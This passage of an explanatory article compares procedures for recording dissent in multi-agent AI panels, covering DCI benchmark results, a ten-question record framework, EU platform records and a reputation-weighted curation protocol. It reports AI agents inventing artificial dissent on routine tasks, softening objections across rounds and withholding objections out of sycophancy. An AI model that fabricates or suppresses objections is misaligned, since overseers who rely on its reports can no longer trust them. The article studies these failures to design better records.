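Recording residual objections separately from the minority report is useful because an agent may accept a decision even though nobody has answered its objection. A record of only dissenting votes would omit that objection.

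### What the procedure costs and achieves

Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks and used another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to rate the results from 1 to 10 without information about which system had produced them. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off.

| Tasks | Number | DCI | Single agent | Free debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile | 5 | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
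| New evidence arrives late | 5 | 9.24 | 9.60 | 8.45 |
| Risk analysis | 5 | 8.48 | 8.85 | 7.83 |
| Competing valid positions | 5 | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.24 |
| Policy analysis | 10 | 8.55 | 8.82 | 8.03 |
| Software architecture | 10 | 8.13 | 8.73 | 5.78 |
| Routine | 5 | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 |
| All tasks | 45 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 |
| Average tokens per task | | 237,565 | 3,809 | 9,458 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than free debate among four agents (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.54). More than half of that lead came from the software architecture tasks, where free debate did very badly. Over all 45 tasks, the lead was 0.49 points and not statistically significant.

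DCI fared worse against a single agent, using about 62 times as many tokens and scoring 0.60 points lower overall. Routine tasks explain only part of the gap, since the domain scores imply that the single agent also led on non-routine tasks, 8.96 to 8.60. DCI beat it only on hidden profile tasks, which test the ability to combine partial views. On the five tasks with competing valid positions, which were meant to show the value of preserving disagreement, DCI scored below both the single agent and free debate.

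It isn't clear which parts of the procedure matter. Removing the agents' roles, the labelled moves or the convergence procedure made no significant difference to the scores. A more varied group of two Gemini agents and two GPT-4o agents averaged 8.71 on five architecture tasks, compared with 8.13 for the standard group.

Prakash argues that DCI's token use is worthwhile when people need to account for a decision, because DCI wrote a minority report in 98% of cases and the other systems wrote none. That is a reasonable defence, but the comparison is uneven because only DCI has a step that produces such a report. Having four agents answer separately and attaching the losing answers to the result would use fewer tokens. Prakash tests a four-agent vote that uses 32,000 tokens per task, but not a version that keeps the losing answers.

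The 98% figure also covers only whether a minority report exists. Nobody checked the reports against what the agents had argued. Since 98% of 45 sessions is 44, at least four of the five routine tasks ended with a minority report even though they had clear answers. Prakash noticed agents creating artificial tensions on those tasks, so some of the recorded dissent was probably invented. Reports may also understate dissent, since even an agent assigned to challenge others may soften its objections from round to round. A result with a dissent section doesn't necessarily cover more problems. The single agent listed 7.3 objections and 10.5 risks per task, compared with 3.8 and 4.3 for DCI.

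### Ten questions for a record

A minority report can be useless to the engineer who opens it a year later. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), that reader should be able to use the record to explain why the group reached its decision, see the limits of what the decision covers, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it.

To find out what a record must contain for these four uses, Brandes considers one question at a time and asks what a reader could no longer do if the record left it unanswered. Without the conditions that a decision depends on, for example, the engineer can't see that replacing the storage system has undermined the approval. This produces ten questions. For the compliance panel, the answers might be:

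| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone claim, and who? | The architecture agent claimed that the system meets the compliance requirements |
| 2. Why was the claim not already settled? | The security reviewer found no evidence of encryption in the file |
| 3. What material did the group consider? | The system file and an audit report |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Five agents, by majority vote |
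| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | The rules require proof of encryption, and the majority accepted the audit report as proof |
| 6. What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Approval of this version of the system until its next major change |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | That anyone has checked the backups |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | The audit report must still describe the storage system in use |
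| 9. Can someone re-derive the decision? | They can recount the votes, but the agents might judge differently in a new run |
| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | New evidence about storage, sent to the head of engineering |

Brandes places dissent under question 2, since disagreement is one reason a claim may be unsettled. A recorded dissent also helps with the second use, because readers can use it to judge how firmly to rely on the result. But the rest of the information about the objection is recorded elsewhere, with the reply under question 5, the gap in the reply under question 7 and the natural condition for reopening the decision under question 8.

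A record can answer all ten questions and still omit dissent. The answer to question 2 could be "the evidence was incomplete", which is true and specific but doesn't reveal that the security reviewer voted against approval. To preserve dissent, a record also has to identify who made each objection and link the objection to its reply.

### Well formed, specific, true and right

Brandes separates four properties that are easy to confuse:

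| Property | What it means | How to test it | A failure in the compliance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record is well formed | Run a program on it | The objection field is empty |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough to use | Have someone read it | "The panel noted some security concerns" |
| Fidelity | The record is true | Compare it with something outside the record | The record lists the security reviewer as in favour |
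| Merits | The decision was right | Review the decision itself | The system doesn't encrypt its data |

A record is sufficient if it is adequate and true. A decision with a sufficient record can still be wrong, but the record makes the mistake easier to find. In one of Brandes's constructed cases, a program flags a change to a clinical trial as important under a rule that covers only changes made after the trial began. The record gives the correct dates, so a reader who applies the rule again can see that the change was made before the trial began and the rule did not apply.

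Brandes tested what automatic checks can catch by writing three realistic records and making 164 defective copies, each with one fault. Of these, 51 lacked a required section. The other 113 had an empty field, lacked a field that the subject area requires, or contained a contradiction, such as a reference to unlisted evidence. A standard validator, which compares a file's structure with a template, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a section and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank.

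Three additional checks caught the remaining faults, but Brandes designed both the faults and the checks, so this shows only that the checks work as intended. More importantly, a false record passed every check. In the true record, two annotators disagreed with a third annotator and a model about whether a dataset entry should carry the label "medical device". In the false one, Brandes changed the third annotator's vote and the model's suggestion to agreement and called the decision unanimous. A reader could detect the change only by comparing the record with a log that the decider hadn't written.

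This worry is realistic. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records, in one case changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

Brandes also examined 25 records from a public EU database, one from each of 25 online platforms. Platforms have to submit a "statement of reasons" when they restrict a user's content or account. The database's format has room for full answers to four of the ten questions and partial answers to two. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it or how to challenge it.

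The platforms could have covered these points in the free-text fields, but they rarely did. One called a user "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which hints that the matter was unsettled, and another explained how a host could get a restriction lifted. None named a way to challenge the decision, although EU law requires platforms to include this in the notice they send to the user. In 18 of the 25 (24 under a stricter reading), no free text explained why the item broke the rule, even though the format has a field for that explanation.

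The sample is small, and a language model graded it before Brandes checked the grades. Many of the decisions probably had no panel and so no dissent to record. Still, the statements are decent evidence of what happens when a rule makes people fill in a form. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Brandes writes that "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer", and the same may be true of a compulsory minority report.

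### Objections that trigger a review

DCI guarantees objections a place in the final record. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses them earlier, to trigger closer scrutiny. Its protocol is for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base and decide which entries to accept.

The system accepts a new entry if nobody objects within a set period, for example three hours for an ordinary topic and six for a sensitive one. A single objection from an established agent stops this if it includes a reason tag such as "unsourced". The entry then goes to a formal vote, optionally after a discussion. Agents can't see one another's votes until voting closes, and votes from agents with better reputations count for more. If the result is unclear, an arbiter examines whether the process was fair.

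The security reviewer's objection would therefore be heard without blocking the decision. Suppose each of the five votes has a weight of 0.5. Four votes in favour and one against total 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, well above the threshold of 0.6 that Johnson uses in simulations, so the entry passes.

An agent with a high enough reputation can later dispute an accepted entry by giving a reason and evidence. A new panel that excludes the original reviewers then considers the case. This works much like a reopen condition, although the protocol doesn't specify in advance what evidence would matter. A limit on disputes prevents an agent from challenging the same entry indefinitely.

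Under the protocol, an agent whose dispute succeeds gains reputation and the agents that approved the faulty entry lose some, but voting against the final decision also lowers an agent's reputation. Each agent's basic score is α/(α + β), where α and β both start at 1. Each vote with the outcome adds 1 to α, and each vote against it adds 1 to β. If we ignore the gradual discounting of old votes, an agent that sides with the outcome in all of ten votes scores 11/12, or 0.92. An agent that dissents in four of the ten scores 7/12, or 0.58, even if all four objections were right. Its later votes then count for less, and it may no longer have enough reputation to file the dispute that would prove it right.

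Another weakness of relying on objections is that silence counts as consent. If the only agent that noticed a problem withholds its objection, as some models often did in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, the entry passes without a vote. Johnson argues that this rule makes sycophantic agents harmless because the system doesn't need their approval. That is true of agents that would vote yes to everything, but not of agents that withhold objections.

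Johnson's simulations don't settle the question, because they leave out the acceptance of unopposed entries, arbitration and real discussion, but they do support keeping votes secret until the end. With 100 simulated agents, 40% of them honest, 82.6% of the entries that the full system accepted were good. This fell to 74.4% when agents could see and copy one another's votes. With a simple majority vote, it was 79.1%.

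A panel could combine the two approaches by deciding simple cases quickly and starting a resource-intensive procedure like DCI only after someone objects. This would avoid using DCI on routine tasks, where it did worst. The panel should collect objections privately before the agents see one another's answers, because if an agent withholds an objection at that point, the case would skip the fuller review.

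### An example record

The record below shows what the compliance panel could publish next to "approved". It adds the evidence, the reply and a reopen condition to Kang and Diponegoro's dissent record. It quotes the objection and the reply directly, because a coordinator's summary could soften them, and links to the original messages so that readers can check the quotes.

Those messages should be in a log that the coordinator can't edit. In Kang and Diponegoro's example, every logged event contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so deleting the reviewer's message later would leave a visible break. The fingerprints can't reveal an objection that nobody logged.

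The record also includes when it was created. Brandes recommends checking that this was soon after the decision, within 24 hours by default, because readers can't distinguish reasons written much later from rationalisations. The names, dates and documents here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve version 3 of the system architecture |
| Decided by | Majority vote of five agents, 4–1, on September 14, 2026, at 10:20 |
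| Objection | "The file contains no evidence that the system encrypts stored data." |
| Author | Security reviewer (AI agent), voted against |
| Target | The architecture agent's claim that the system meets the storage requirement |
| Why it counts against the claim | The rules require proof of encryption before approval |
| Evidence | None of the 12 configuration documents in the file mentions encryption of stored data |
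| Reply | "The audit report of June 2 shows encryption of the main database, and the backups only copy files from it." (Compliance officer, AI agent) |
| Objector's response | "I accept the report for the main database. We haven't seen the backup settings, so the copies may not stay encrypted." |
| Status of the objection | Answered for the main database. The majority considers it answered for the backups too, but the security reviewer doesn't |
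| What the approval does not establish | That anyone has checked the backups |
| Reopen if | The company replaces its storage system, the auditor corrects the report, or anyone finds an unencrypted backup |
| Where to send new evidence | Head of engineering, who also reviews these conditions before every major change |
| Original messages | Numbers 17, 22 and 25 in the panel's log |
| Record created | September 14, 2026, at 11:00 |
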